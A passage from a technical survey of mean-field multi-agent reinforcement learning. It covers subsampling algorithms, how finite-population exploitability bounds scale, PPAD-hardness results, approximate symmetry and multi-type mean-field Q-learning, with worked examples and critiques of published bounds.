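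Li and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator that Lowe and colleagues had also used. In cooperative navigation, $N$ agents try to cover $N$ landmarks and share a penalty equal to the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent. Li and colleagues compared a permutation-invariant critic with an ordinary network, a graph network and a mean-action critic adapted from MF-Q, all with about the same number of weights. With 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, the permutation-invariant critic learned faster or reached a higher reward than the others. The results were similar in a task where agents push a ball to a target.

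These results support the critic's design more than the algorithm. For 15 or more agents, Li and colleagues built every method on MADDPG instead of PPO because MADDPG learned faster, and their actors were ordinary networks throughout. Giving both critics the same number of weights also handicapped the ordinary one, which had only 7 units in each hidden layer with 200 agents, compared with 187 in the permutation-invariant critic.

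### Learning from a sample of agents

A small random sample of agents can be used to estimate the state of a large population, as in an opinion poll. If half the agents are in some state, a sample of 10 estimates that share with a typical error of 16 percentage points, and a sample of 100 with an error of 5, almost regardless of the population's size. Small samples often miss rare states, though. If 1% of a fleet of robots has broken down, a sample of 10 includes no broken robots about 90% of the time.

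Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. In their model, a global agent works with $n$ identical local agents, as a dispatcher might work with warehouse robots. The reward is

$$r(s,a)=r_g(s_g,a_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i)$$

where $g$ marks the dispatcher. A robot's next state depends on its own state and action and on the dispatcher's state, so robots affect one another only through the dispatcher. A computer virus does not fit this model, because each computer's risk depends directly on the others.

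An exact mean-field Q-table for this problem grows like $n^{|Z|}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs of one robot. With two states and two actions, that factor is $10^{12}$ for 1,000 robots. SUBSAMPLE-MFQ replaces $n$ with $k$, and for $k=10$ the factor is $10^4$. The algorithm learns a plan for a small team and then applies it to the full one:

1. Keep the dispatcher and $k$ robots, ignore the rest, and average the robots' rewards over these $k$.
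2. Set up a table of zeros. Each entry stands for the dispatcher's state and action, one robot's state and action, and the distribution of states and actions among the other $k-1$ robots.
3. For each entry, draw $m$ possible next states from a simulator. Replace the entry with the reward plus $\gamma$ times the average, over the draws, of the best value available next.
4. Repeat step 3 until the table settles. The highest-valued actions form a joint plan for the dispatcher and $k$ robots.
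5. To act in the full system, the dispatcher draws $k$ robots at random at every step and carries out its own part of the plan for them.
6. Each robot draws $k-1$ others at random and carries out its own part of the plan for that group.

(If $k$ is small compared with $|Z|$, the algorithm instead uses a table that lists the robots separately, since that is smaller.) Robots that draw different groups follow slightly different plans, and the bound on the total loss allows for this. With high probability,

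$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_k}\le\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,\ln\!\left(c\,k^{|A_l|+\frac12}\right)}+\frac{4}{\sqrt k}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the largest possible reward, $|A_l|$ is the number of actions a robot has, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the rewards and the numbers of states and actions. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the bound, and the number of robots hardly matters once it is much larger than $k$.

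The bound gives the rate of improvement but is too loose for choosing $k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and two states and two actions per agent, the bound for a very large population stays above 10, the highest total reward possible, until $k$ reaches almost 1,500. Anand and colleagues emphasise the case where $k$ grows like $\log n$, since the table then grows only like a power of $\log n$. But the gap then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, which falls only from 0.38 to 0.27 when the population rises from a thousand to a million.

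Their experiments were small and never reached the hundreds of agents that the method is meant for. In a task with eight local agents on a 6 × 6 grid, learning from fewer than eight reduced the reward only slightly. In a traffic game modelled on Gaussian squeeze, with 8 and 50 agents, smaller samples greatly shortened the computation, while larger samples earned more reward. The theory also assumes that the robots are identical except for types that the designer writes into their states. Anand and colleagues suggest that graphons, which describe how strongly each pair of agents interacts, could allow for more variety.

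### Taking turns

SUBSAMPLE-MFQ requires every robot to look up the states of $k-1$ others at every step. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) removed this requirement. Their dispatcher sees the states of $k$ robots, and each robot sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. That may be too little information for the best joint policy, so they look for an approximate Nash equilibrium between the dispatcher's policy and one policy that all robots share, updating the two policies in turn.

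The dispatcher first learns a best response to the robots' fixed policy by Q-learning on a sample of $k$ robots. Then the dispatcher's policy is fixed and the robots learn. Learning is harder for the robots because the dispatcher reacts to robots that any single robot cannot see, so a robot's observations don't determine the probabilities of what happens next. The algorithm therefore simulates $k$ copies of a robot that use the same policy and move one after another within each time step, so that the simulation always contains the $k$ states to which the dispatcher reacts.

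After each turn, the algorithm compares the new policy's estimated total reward with the old policy's. It keeps the new policy if the reward rises by more than a tolerance, goes back to the old one if the reward is clearly lower, and stops if the difference is within the tolerance. Both sides share one reward, so every accepted change raises the same total, which cannot rise forever. With $k=100$, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the theorem allows for 100 rounds. At the end, with high probability, neither side can gain more than $1/\sqrt k$, up to constants and logarithms, by changing its policy alone.

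Taking turns also makes large action sets easier to handle, because when the robots' policy is fixed, the dispatcher needs only the distribution of their states, not their actions. For robots with five states and ten actions, the amount of data in the 2024 bound grows at least like $k^{50}$, and in the 2026 bound like $k^{14.5}$.

The tradeoff is a weaker kind of guarantee. The 2024 bound measures the distance from the best joint policy, while the 2026 bound only rules out gains from one side changing its policy alone. Under the 2026 bound, the two sides may therefore settle on the worse of two equilibria.

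### Learning which summary matters

A sample saves effort but still describes the population state by state, although rewards often depend on much less. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, assume that the population affects rewards and transitions only through a short list of averages,

$$m=\sum_{x,a}\nu(x,a)\,f(x,a)$$

where $\nu(x,a)$ is the share of agents that are in state $x$ and take action $a$. The feature map $f$ is unknown, and the algorithm has to learn it from logged data, without trying out new behaviour. Each of the $N$ records follows one agent and also contains $K$ randomly sampled state-action pairs from the population around it at each time step.

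Even a perfect summary of the present is not enough to determine an action's value. Makkar and colleagues state this as Proposition 1 and prove it with a two-step game. In the first step, each agent goes left or right and receives no reward, and the summary is always 0 because the crowd does not matter yet. In the second step, an agent on the left receives a reward equal to the fraction of the population on the left. Going left is therefore worth 1 if everyone else goes left and 0 if everyone else goes right, but the first-step summary is 0 in both cases.

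A Q-function that takes only the agent's state, its action and the current summary of the population cannot be correct for every population policy. Makkar and colleagues avoid this problem by making the value depend on the whole sequence of future summaries.

The algorithm considers many candidate models, each with its own features, rewards and transitions, and keeps all those that fit the data almost as well as the best one. For every population policy, it takes the most optimistic estimate of what a deviating agent could earn and the most pessimistic estimate of what a conforming agent earns, then chooses the policy with the smallest difference between the two. The bound on this policy's exploitability has one term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and another like $1/\sqrt K$, so even unlimited records cannot make up for small population samples. The data need to cover one policy near equilibrium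 and one good response to it, but not every possible deviation. The full search takes too much computation to run, so the experiments test only the part that learns the summary.

The test is a routing game inspired by supply chains. Each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations, passing through one of four nodes in a first layer and one of four in a second. There are 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 choices of nodes, giving 400 state-action pairs. The routing network has only $20+16+20=56$ edges, each route uses three of them, and the delay on an edge grows with its load. The 56 loads are therefore all an agent needs to know about the population.

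Makkar and colleagues trained six models to predict rewards, with the same training budget and data:

| Model | What it receives about the population |
|---|---|
| Single-agent | Nothing |
| Raw mean | The average of 26 zeros and ones that encode each agent's origin, destination and action |
| Learned summary | The average of features that the network learns |
| Full histogram | The share of the sample in each of the 400 pairs |
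| Sampled oracle | The 56 edge loads, computed from the sample |
| Exact oracle | The 56 edge loads of the whole population |

They then solved the game each model predicted and measured the exploitability of the resulting policy under the true rewards. With 200,000 records and 1,024 sampled agents in each, the two oracles did best and were about equal, followed by the learned summary, the raw mean, and the single-agent model. The order was the same for prediction error and exploitability.

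The raw mean averages agents' origins and nodes separately, so it loses the link between them. Suppose half the agents start at origin 1 and half at origin 2, and half of all agents go through node 1. The raw mean is the same whether everyone from origin 1 uses node 1 or nobody does, but the load on the edge from origin 1 to node 1 is ½ in the first case and 0 in the second. The learned model processes each agent's whole route before averaging, so it can distinguish the two cases. With only one sampled agent, there is nothing to average, and the learned model's advantage disappeared.

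The full histogram contains all 56 loads and more, but on average it did worse than the learned summary. Its network had to learn which of 400 noisy numbers belong to the same edge. Makkar and colleagues note that a different architecture or more training could change this result.

The game also favours a learned summary because its rewards depend on only a few averages and the logged rewards contain no noise. It lasts one step, so there are no future summaries to predict and the difficulty in Proposition 1 cannot arise.

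## How many agents are enough for the approximation to hold?

A mean-field equilibrium is exact only for infinitely many agents. When $N$ agents follow its policy, the share of agents in each state fluctuates around the predicted share, and one agent may gain by deviating. This gain is the policy's exploitability in the $N$-agent game, and the approximation is good if it is small. The gain shrinks as $N$ grows, at a rate that depends on how smoothly rewards vary with the population distribution and on whether the dynamics dampen or amplify the fluctuations.

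### Why the error usually falls like one over the square root of N

Suppose $N$ drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 unit of time and a bridge that takes 1 unit when half the drivers use it. There is a mean-field equilibrium in which each driver takes the bridge with probability ½. The actual share $x$ on the bridge typically misses one half by 5 percentage points with 100 drivers, and by half a point with 10,000. What a driver can gain by always taking the road depends on how the bridge's travel time behaves near one half:

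| Travel time on the bridge | Gain with 100 drivers | Gain with 10,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: $1+2(x-½)$ | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Kink: slope 1 below one half, slope 3 above | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Jump: 1 up to one half, 2 above | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the straight line, busy and quiet days cancel out, leaving only the driver's own effect on the bridge, which is proportional to $1/N$. With the kink, a busy day slows the bridge more than a quiet day speeds it up, so the bridge is slower on average than the infinite model predicts. That gap is proportional to the size of the fluctuations, $1/\sqrt N$. With the jump, the bridge is overloaded half the time however many drivers there are, and the gain never shrinks.

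The proof in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method for learning from logged data with thousands of agents, has the same two error terms, $1/\sqrt N$ from the random behaviour of the agents who conform and $1/N$ from the agent who deviates. The $1/\sqrt N$ term is larger, so halving the error usually takes four times as many agents.

*An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) explains that each agent's state depends less on any particular other agent as the population grows. Any two agents therefore become nearly independent, an effect physicists call propagation of chaos. Averages over $N$ independent agents fluctuate like $1/\sqrt N$, but common noise, which affects all agents, does not average out.

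The rate can be better or worse than $1/\sqrt N$:

- In games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the gain falls like $1/N$, according to *Nash Bounds for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Games with Continuous Types* (2026). This holds even if the deviating agent can see everyone's state.
- *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) covers rewards that respond to a small change $\delta$ in the population by up to $\delta^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The rate is then $N^{-\alpha/2}$. With $\alpha=½$, halving the error takes 16 times as many agents.
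- If states and actions are continuous and together have $d\ge3$ dimensions, the bound by Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, falls only like $N^{-1/d}$. For a drone with three coordinates of position and three of thrust, halving it takes 64 times as many agents. If rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a few smooth averages, this slowdown should not arise, since each average fluctuates like $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension.

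All these results concern how well the policy from a mean-field equilibrium performs in the finite game. In the other direction, Guo and Laurière note that equilibria of the finite games do not always converge to a mean-field equilibrium as $N$ grows, and other researchers have found counterexamples.

### How errors build up over time

In a game with many steps, a chance imbalance today changes where agents go tomorrow. Yardim and colleagues describe this with a number $L$, which caps how much one step can magnify the difference between two populations that follow the same policy:

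$$\lVert\Gamma_P(\mu,\pi)-\Gamma_P(\mu',\pi)\rVert_1\le L\,\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert_1$$

If rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to the population distribution, the exploitability of the equilibrium policy over a horizon of $H$ steps is at most

$$C\,\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\left(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $N$ or $H$. The sum appears because the agents' random moves add a new deviation of order $1/\sqrt N$ at every step, while the dynamics multiply the old deviation by up to $L$.

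For $H=20$, the sum is about 2 if $L=½$, 20 if $L=1$, and about 6,650 if $L=1.5$. Since the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, a game with $L=1.5$ needs about 110,000 times as many agents as one with $L=1$ for the same guarantee.

In the computer-virus game, each day multiplies a small difference in the infected share $\mu$ by $1.5-\pi-\mu$, where $\pi$ is the repair rate. This factor is largest, 1.5, when nobody repairs and almost no computer is infected, because each new infection then spreads freely. At the equilibrium where half the computers are infected and owners repair a quarter of the time, it is 0.75, so chance differences shrink over time. $L$ is a worst case over all populations and policies, so the bound can be far too loose for a particular equilibrium.

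If the population does not affect the transitions, $L$ is at most 1, and the bound grows only like $H^3/\sqrt N$.

### A game that amplifies small differences

Yardim and colleagues also proved that the required number of agents sometimes does grow exponentially with $H$. In one game with six states and two actions, the mean-field policy has an exploitability proportional to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, which is about a million agents for $H=20$ and $10^{12}$ for $H=40$. An agent can earn at most $H$ in total, so this exploitability is a fixed fraction of the maximum return.

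Each agent starts on the left or right with equal probability and picks action A or B. Four further states record the side and the action. The agents then all draw a new side. If exactly half of them were on the left, the probability of drawing left is one half. For each percentage point that the share on the left is above or below one half, this probability moves by eight percentage points, until it reaches 0 or 1.

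In an infinite population, the split stays even for ever. In a finite one, it starts slightly uneven by chance, and the imbalance grows eightfold every two steps. With a million agents and a typical starting imbalance, the larger side grows like this:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the larger side | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% |

Once all agents are on the same side, they stay together. With $10^{12}$ agents this takes about 14 steps instead of eight.

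The rewards, which agents receive at every second step, turn this into a loss. Apart from small bonuses, action A pays the share of agents on the agent's own side divided by the share on the larger side, and B pays the share on the opposite side divided by the same number. When the split is even, both actions pay 1. One of the bonuses favours the less popular action, so the mean-field equilibrium is to choose A and B equally often. After the population has tipped to one side, A pays 1 and B pays 0. An agent that keeps mixing earns ½ on average, and one that always picks A earns 1. (The printed best response picks B on the right, but the reward formula favours A on both sides.)

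With a million agents and 20 steps, six of the ten rewards come after the population has tipped. Always picking A therefore gains about 3, and the maximum return is about 10.

The figure $2^H$ describes how the requirement grows and is not a head count. The proof's explicit lower bound on the gain is roughly

$$\frac H4-24-\frac59\log_5N$$

which is negative for short games. With 1,000 agents it turns positive only after about 106 steps, and if $N$ is as large as $2^H$, only after about 2,200. The direct calculation shows that the game itself is harsher than the theorem: at $H=20$ even $10^{12}$ agents, a million times more than $2^{20}$, are too few.

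Yardim and colleagues point out that the finite game has a simple policy whose time-averaged exploitability is at most of order $\log N/H$. The mean-field calculation misses this policy because it assumes that the split stays even.

### The stationary case

A stationary game has a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a horizon. If no policy's dynamics can widen the gap between two populations, meaning that $L$ is at most 1, Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability by a constant times

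$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N}$$

The error bound shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but raising the discount factor from $\gamma=0.9$ to $0.99$ multiplies the bound by 1,000. Offsetting that increase takes a million times as many agents.

Without the condition on the dynamics, the rate itself can fail. For every $\gamma$ above $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, there is a game in which the exploitability is at least of order

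$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$$

The game is a variant of the left-right game. A chance imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$ that doubles every two steps becomes large after about $\log_2N$ steps. By then, discounting multiplies rewards by $\gamma^{\log_2N}=N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, which explains the exponent. With a million agents, the imbalance becomes large after about 20 steps, when rewards have 12% of their full weight for $\gamma=0.9$ and 82% for $\gamma=0.99$.

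Halving this error takes about 96 times as many agents at $\gamma=0.9$ and about $6\times10^{20}$ times as many at $\gamma=0.99$, compared with four times as many under the square-root rule. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the reduction in error from adding agents shrinks to zero.

### When the equilibrium itself is hard to find

So far we have assumed that the designer already has the equilibrium and only needs to know how good it is. But computing it can be intractable. Computer scientists express this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes these as problems that are guaranteed to have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most like a power of the problem's size.

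The best-known problem in this class is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game from its payoff tables. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that Chen, Deng and Teng proved this problem PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in the class and as hard as any other problem in it. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore yield efficient algorithms for the whole class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this is unproven.

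Yardim and colleagues proved that three mean-field problems are PPAD-complete as well:

- In a stationary game, finding a distribution that a given policy keeps approximately stable. This is only one of the two equilibrium conditions, and the policy does not even have to be a good one.
- Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with two time steps, even if the population has no effect on the transitions.
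- The same two-step problem when rewards are linear in the distribution. Here the proof requires the desired precision to be part of the input, so an algorithm that is fast at moderate precision remains possible.

In the linear case, a crowd can encode a two-player game. Half the agents start in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. In the second step, it receives that strategy's payoff against the mix of strategies in the other half. The fraction of a half that picks a strategy corresponds to the probability that a single player would pick it. An equilibrium of the crowd is therefore an equilibrium of the two-player game, so any fast method for solving the crowd's game would also solve the two-player game.

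For the stationary problem, Yardim and colleagues encode a circuit instead. Each state represents one gate, and the fraction of agents in that state stores the gate's value. The distribution is stable only if the gates' values are all consistent with one another. Taking the population to infinity removes the dependence on $N$ but not this kind of computational difficulty.

### What the worst cases leave open

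Yardim and colleagues stress that these results are not a reason to abandon mean-field games. The results show that no theorem can guarantee accuracy or speed for every game with well-behaved rewards and transitions, and they identify assumptions that help. The hard games were constructed deliberately, and PPAD-completeness concerns how running time grows with the number of states, so it does not rule out solving a particular small game.

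If the population does not affect the transitions, errors in finite-horizon games no longer grow exponentially, but solving the two-step games above is still PPAD-complete. If rewards are also monotone, meaning that they fall as crowding increases, the equilibrium becomes tractable because fictitious play and online mirror descent then have convergence guarantees.

Many realistic games lack the first property, that an agent's transitions don't depend on the population. Of the three standard examples Guo and Laurière use, only the one about crowds moving through a room has it. The other two are an epidemic and a traffic model in which congestion determines how long a driver stays on each stretch of road. The approximation can still be accurate in such games, since amplification depends on the dynamics near the equilibrium, as with the virus. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*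 (2026) guarantees an exploitability of at most $C/\sqrt N$ when only some agents act at each step, if a measure of how strongly agents' transitions depend on the population stays below 1. If the dependence is too strong for the agents that act, no batch size satisfies this condition.

### Agents that are only roughly alike

The bounds so far assume identical agents. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption by turning any game with $N$ different agents into a mean-field game. For each agent, they average its rewards and transitions over every way of shuffling the others, so that these depend on the others only through their distribution. They then average over the agents and extend the result smoothly from distributions made of fractions like $3/N$ to all distributions.

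Two numbers measure how much this distorts the original game. $\alpha$ is the largest error in any agent's transition probabilities, and $\beta$ is the largest error in any agent's reward. If everyone follows the equilibrium policy of the averaged game, the most that any agent can gain is of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\alpha\right)H^2\left(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)+\beta H$$

Adding agents reduces only the $1/\sqrt N$ term in the bound. The effect of differences in rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while differences in dynamics can compound from step to step. Even with $L=1$ and ten steps, a difference in dynamics adds 100 times as much to the bound as an equal difference in rewards.

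If $L$ is not to grow with the population, each agent's influence on any other must be at most of order $1/N$. A market in which one firm makes a third of all sales does not meet this condition, however many small firms join it.

Cont and Hu measure differences in rewards more leniently, using a root-mean-square average over the agents, so a few unusual ones matter little. If ten agents out of 1,000 have rewards that are off by 0.5 and the rest match the model, the worst-case error is 0.5 but the root-mean-square error is 0.05. Differences in transitions are still measured by the worst case. The tradeoff is that their theorem limits only the average gain from deviating, and the ten unusual agents may gain much more than the average. For identical agents, Diete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, proved the stronger property that the gain becomes small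 for every agent at once, whatever its starting characteristics.

### Learning from the N agents themselves

Yardim and He also showed that a designer can learn without ever writing down the mean-field game. All $N$ agents follow the same policy in the real game or a simulator of it, and the algorithm updates a table of Q-values from the states, actions and rewards of just one of them. After $M$ episodes, the average squared error, measured against the Q-values of the infinite game, is of order

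$$\frac1M+\frac1N+\alpha^2+\beta^2$$

Their full algorithm, Symm-PMD, alternates this evaluation with a regularised form of mirror descent. If the averaged game is monotone, reaching a precision $\varepsilon$ takes of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes, whatever the number of agents, though halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many episodes. The resulting exploitability is of order

$$\frac1\tau\left(\varepsilon+\alpha+\beta+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)+\tau$$

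where $\tau$ is the temperature of the entropy bonus. A low temperature reduces the bias but magnifies every other error. Even with identical agents and unlimited episodes, the best choice is $\tau=N^{-1/4}$, and the bound then falls only like $N^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many agents, whereas a designer who already has the exact equilibrium needs only four times as many.

Yardim and He tested Symm-PMD on a rock-paper-scissors game with 2,000 agents and ten steps, and on an epidemic with 1,000 agents and 20 steps. Agents' rewards differed by about 0.1 in both, and their transitions also differed by about 0.1 in the epidemic. A version that learns a separate policy for each agent can in principle reach an exact equilibrium, but it had trouble converging. Symm-PMD quickly reached low exploitability and ran 60% faster.

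They also trained neural networks in a game with 1,000 taxis, 128 steps and more than a billion states. One shared policy earned more than policies that also received each taxi's identity, and training a separate network for each taxi did worst. The test measured only average reward, so it does not show how much a single taxi could gain by deviating (exploitability).

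## What changes when the population is divided into known types?

Modelling a mixed population with a single average or distribution leaves an error that adding agents does not remove. If the designer knows which agents belong to which type, such as predators and prey or cars and lorries, each type can have its own average or distribution. This removes the error caused by differences between types, but not the error caused by differences within a type.

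### One mean action for each type

Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, extended MF-Q in this way. An agent sorts its neighbours into $M$ types and computes a mean action $\bar a^j_m$ for each type $m$. MF-Q assumes that an agent's value is an average over pairs. The multi-type version assumes an average over small sets of neighbours, each with one member of every type:

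$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol a)=\frac1X\sum_{i=1}^{X}Q^j\big(s,a^j,a_1^{k_i},\dots,a_M^{k_i}\big)$$

Here $X$ is the number of sets and $a_m^{k_i}$ is the action of the type-$m$ member of set $i$. Placeholder agents fill the gaps if the types differ in size. The Taylor argument then runs as it does for a single type: the deviations from each type's mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$Q^j(s,\boldsymbol a)\approx Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j_1,\dots,\bar a^j_M)$$

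The sets appear only in the derivation, and the algorithm, MTMFQ, never forms them. It trains in the same way as MF-Q, with $M$ mean actions in place of one:

$$Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j_1,\dots,\bar a^j_M)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j_1,\dots,\bar a^j_M)+\alpha\left[r^j+\gamma\,v^j(s')\right]$$

where $v^j(s')$ is the value of the next state, as in MF-Q.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that spins up or down and has four neighbours. It gets a reward of 2 for matching both its left and top neighbours and −2 for matching both its right and bottom ones. In two rounds out of three, the left and top neighbours spin up and the others spin down. In the remaining round, the directions are reversed. Half the neighbours spin up every time, so MF-Q uses the same mean action in all three rounds. The agent learns to always spin up and gets 2, 2 and −2,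 an average of 0.67. If the left and top neighbours are one type and the right and bottom neighbours another, the agent's inputs differ between the two situations, and it can learn to get 2 in every round.

### How much types reduce the error

The theorems on types concern the average deviation, the average distance between an agent's action, written as a list of zeros and ones, and the mean that replaces it. Suppose half the agents always attack, written (1, 0), and half always move, written (0, 1). The shared mean is (½, ½), and every agent's action is $\sqrt{¼+¼}\approx0.71$ away from it. If attackers and movers are treated as separate types, each agent's action equals its type's mean, so the deviation is zero.

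In general, let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the sizes of the two types, with $N=K_1+K_2$. Let $\varepsilon_m$ cap the average deviation of type $m$ from its own mean, and let $\alpha_m$ be the distance between that mean and the shared one. By the triangle inequality, the average deviation is at most

$$\frac{K_1\varepsilon_1+K_2\varepsilon_2}{N}+\frac{K_1\alpha_1+K_2\alpha_2}{N}$$

with one shared mean, and at most the left-hand fraction alone with two. In the example both $\varepsilon$s are 0 and both $\alpha$s are 0.71.

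This compares two upper bounds rather than two deviations. With squared distances the comparison is exact, because a mean minimises the sum of squares:

$$\frac1N\sum_k\lVert a_k-\bar a\rVert^2=\frac1N\sum_m\sum_{k\in m}\lVert a_k-\bar a_m\rVert^2+\sum_m\frac{K_m}{N}\lVert\bar a_m-\bar a\rVert^2$$

Splitting the population therefore never raises the average squared deviation, and it lowers it by exactly the spread between the types' means.

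The square also belongs in the bound on the Q-function. If $L$ caps how sharply the function curves, and $\delta_i$ joins together the deviations of all the members of set $i$, then

$$\left|Q^j(s,\boldsymbol a)-Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j_1,\dots,\bar a^j_M)\right|\le\frac L2\cdot\frac1X\sum_{i=1}^X\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$$

The paper gives this bound with $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ in place of $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$ because a step in the proof drops the square. This is valid only when the norm is at most 1. If two types each spread evenly over ten actions, the norm is about 1.34, so the printed bound is $0.67L$ and the correct bound is $0.9L$. For the attackers and movers, the correct bound falls from $L/4$ to zero when they are treated as separate types.

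A large deviation does not always mean a large error. If an attack has the same effect whoever makes it, and effects add up, a single mean is exact for discrete actions, even at a deviation of 0.71. Types help most when an action's effect depends on who takes it, for instance when an enemy's attack hurts an agent but an ally's attack helps it.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also state that MTMFQ converges to within a fixed distance of the Nash Q-values. Their proof needs the same strict condition on stage games as the MF-Q proof. The printed distance contains a term proportional to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and the theorem requires $\alpha$ to shrink to zero. The term therefore grows without limit, but Q-values stay bounded when rewards are bounded, so the bound fails as printed.

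### Three tests in MAgent

The experiments used three games built on MAgent, which also hosts Battle. The baselines were MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 episodes against copies of itself with slightly different rewards, and the trained teams then played one another. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues averaged their results over 50 repetitions and warn that individual runs varied widely.

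In Multi Team Battle, four teams of 72 agents fight each other, and each team is treated as a known type. The reward for a kill is 80, 90 or 100 depending on the victim's team, so it helps agents to know which team is doing what. MTMFQ learned fastest and won 60% of 1,000 face-off games, compared with about 25% if the four teams were equally strong. MF-AC did worst in training and never reached a positive total reward.

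The team assignments may have helped MTMFQ. It always played team A, which earned the most for killing team D's soldiers, and MF-AC always played team D. Independent Q-learning played the team that earned the most for killing team A's soldiers. Because the algorithms never swapped teams, the 60% result does not separate the quality of the learner from the effect of which opponents it faced.

Battle-Gathering adds food that gives a reward of 80 to the agent that captures it. MTMFQ converged after about 1,500 episodes, compared with about 1,800 for the others, and again won most often.

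In Predator Prey, the agents do not know the types. Two groups of 45 slow predators hunt two groups of 90 faster prey that cannot attack. MTMFQ estimates each agent's type by clustering recent actions, which is easy here because prey mostly move and predators mostly attack. It did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, for the first 600 episodes, but it converged after about 1,300 episodes while they took 1,700. The algorithms rotated through the four groups over 800 games, which makes this the fairest of the three contests. MTMFQ still won the most games, though by a smaller margin than in the earlier contests.

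### The price of more types

The network's input grows in proportion to the number of types. With ten actions, one shared mean is a list of 10 numbers, while five types need 50. The training data also cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. Ninety-nine neighbours can produce about $3.9\times10^{12}$ different sets of action counts if they form one type, and about $9\times10^{25}$ if they form three types of 33.

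Each mean also covers fewer agents, so it fluctuates more from step to step. The agents respond to the previous step's mean, which is then a less accurate estimate of the current one.

The best number of types probably lies between one and the number of agents, and depends on how much data there is. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues argue that adding types only increases computation and carries no risk of overfitting, since the Q-function becomes exact with one type per agent. Their argument holds for what the Q-function can represent, but with one type per agent it is the joint critic again, which learned nothing in Gaussian squeeze with 500 agents.

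### One distribution for each sub-population

With infinitely many agents of each type, a distribution takes the place of each mean action. In the discrete-time model of *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026), every population has its own rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. Write $\boldsymbol\mu=(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^M)$ for all the distributions together. A stationary equilibrium then satisfies, for every population $i$,

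$$\mu^i=\Gamma^i(\boldsymbol\mu,\pi^i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^i(\boldsymbol\mu,\pi^i)=\max_\pi V^i(\boldsymbol\mu,\pi)$$

These are the two conditions of an ordinary mean-field game, applied to each population. The populations affect one another only because each $\Gamma^i$ and $V^i$ depends on the distributions of all the populations.

Every agent in this model is selfish. *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (Fujii, 2020) compares it with a model in which the members of each population cooperate among themselves, and with a mixture in which only some populations cooperate internally. *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations* (Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière, 2018) also considers cooperation between populations.

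In the two-road game, road A always takes 1 unit of time, and road B takes as long as the fraction of drivers on it. Suppose the drivers belong to two equally large firms, which send shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of all traffic down B. If the first firm's drivers cooperate with each other, they minimise their total time, $x_1(x_1+x_2)+(½-x_1)$, which for a given $x_2$ is lowest when $2x_1+x_2=1$. Selfish drivers choose B as long as it takes less than 1 unit.

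| Who cooperates | Traffic on B | Firm 1's average time | Firm 2's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Only firm 1's drivers, with each other | 75% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Each firm's drivers, with each other | 67% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All drivers | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When only firm 1 cooperates, its restraint helps its selfish rivals more than itself, though it still does better than if nobody cooperated.

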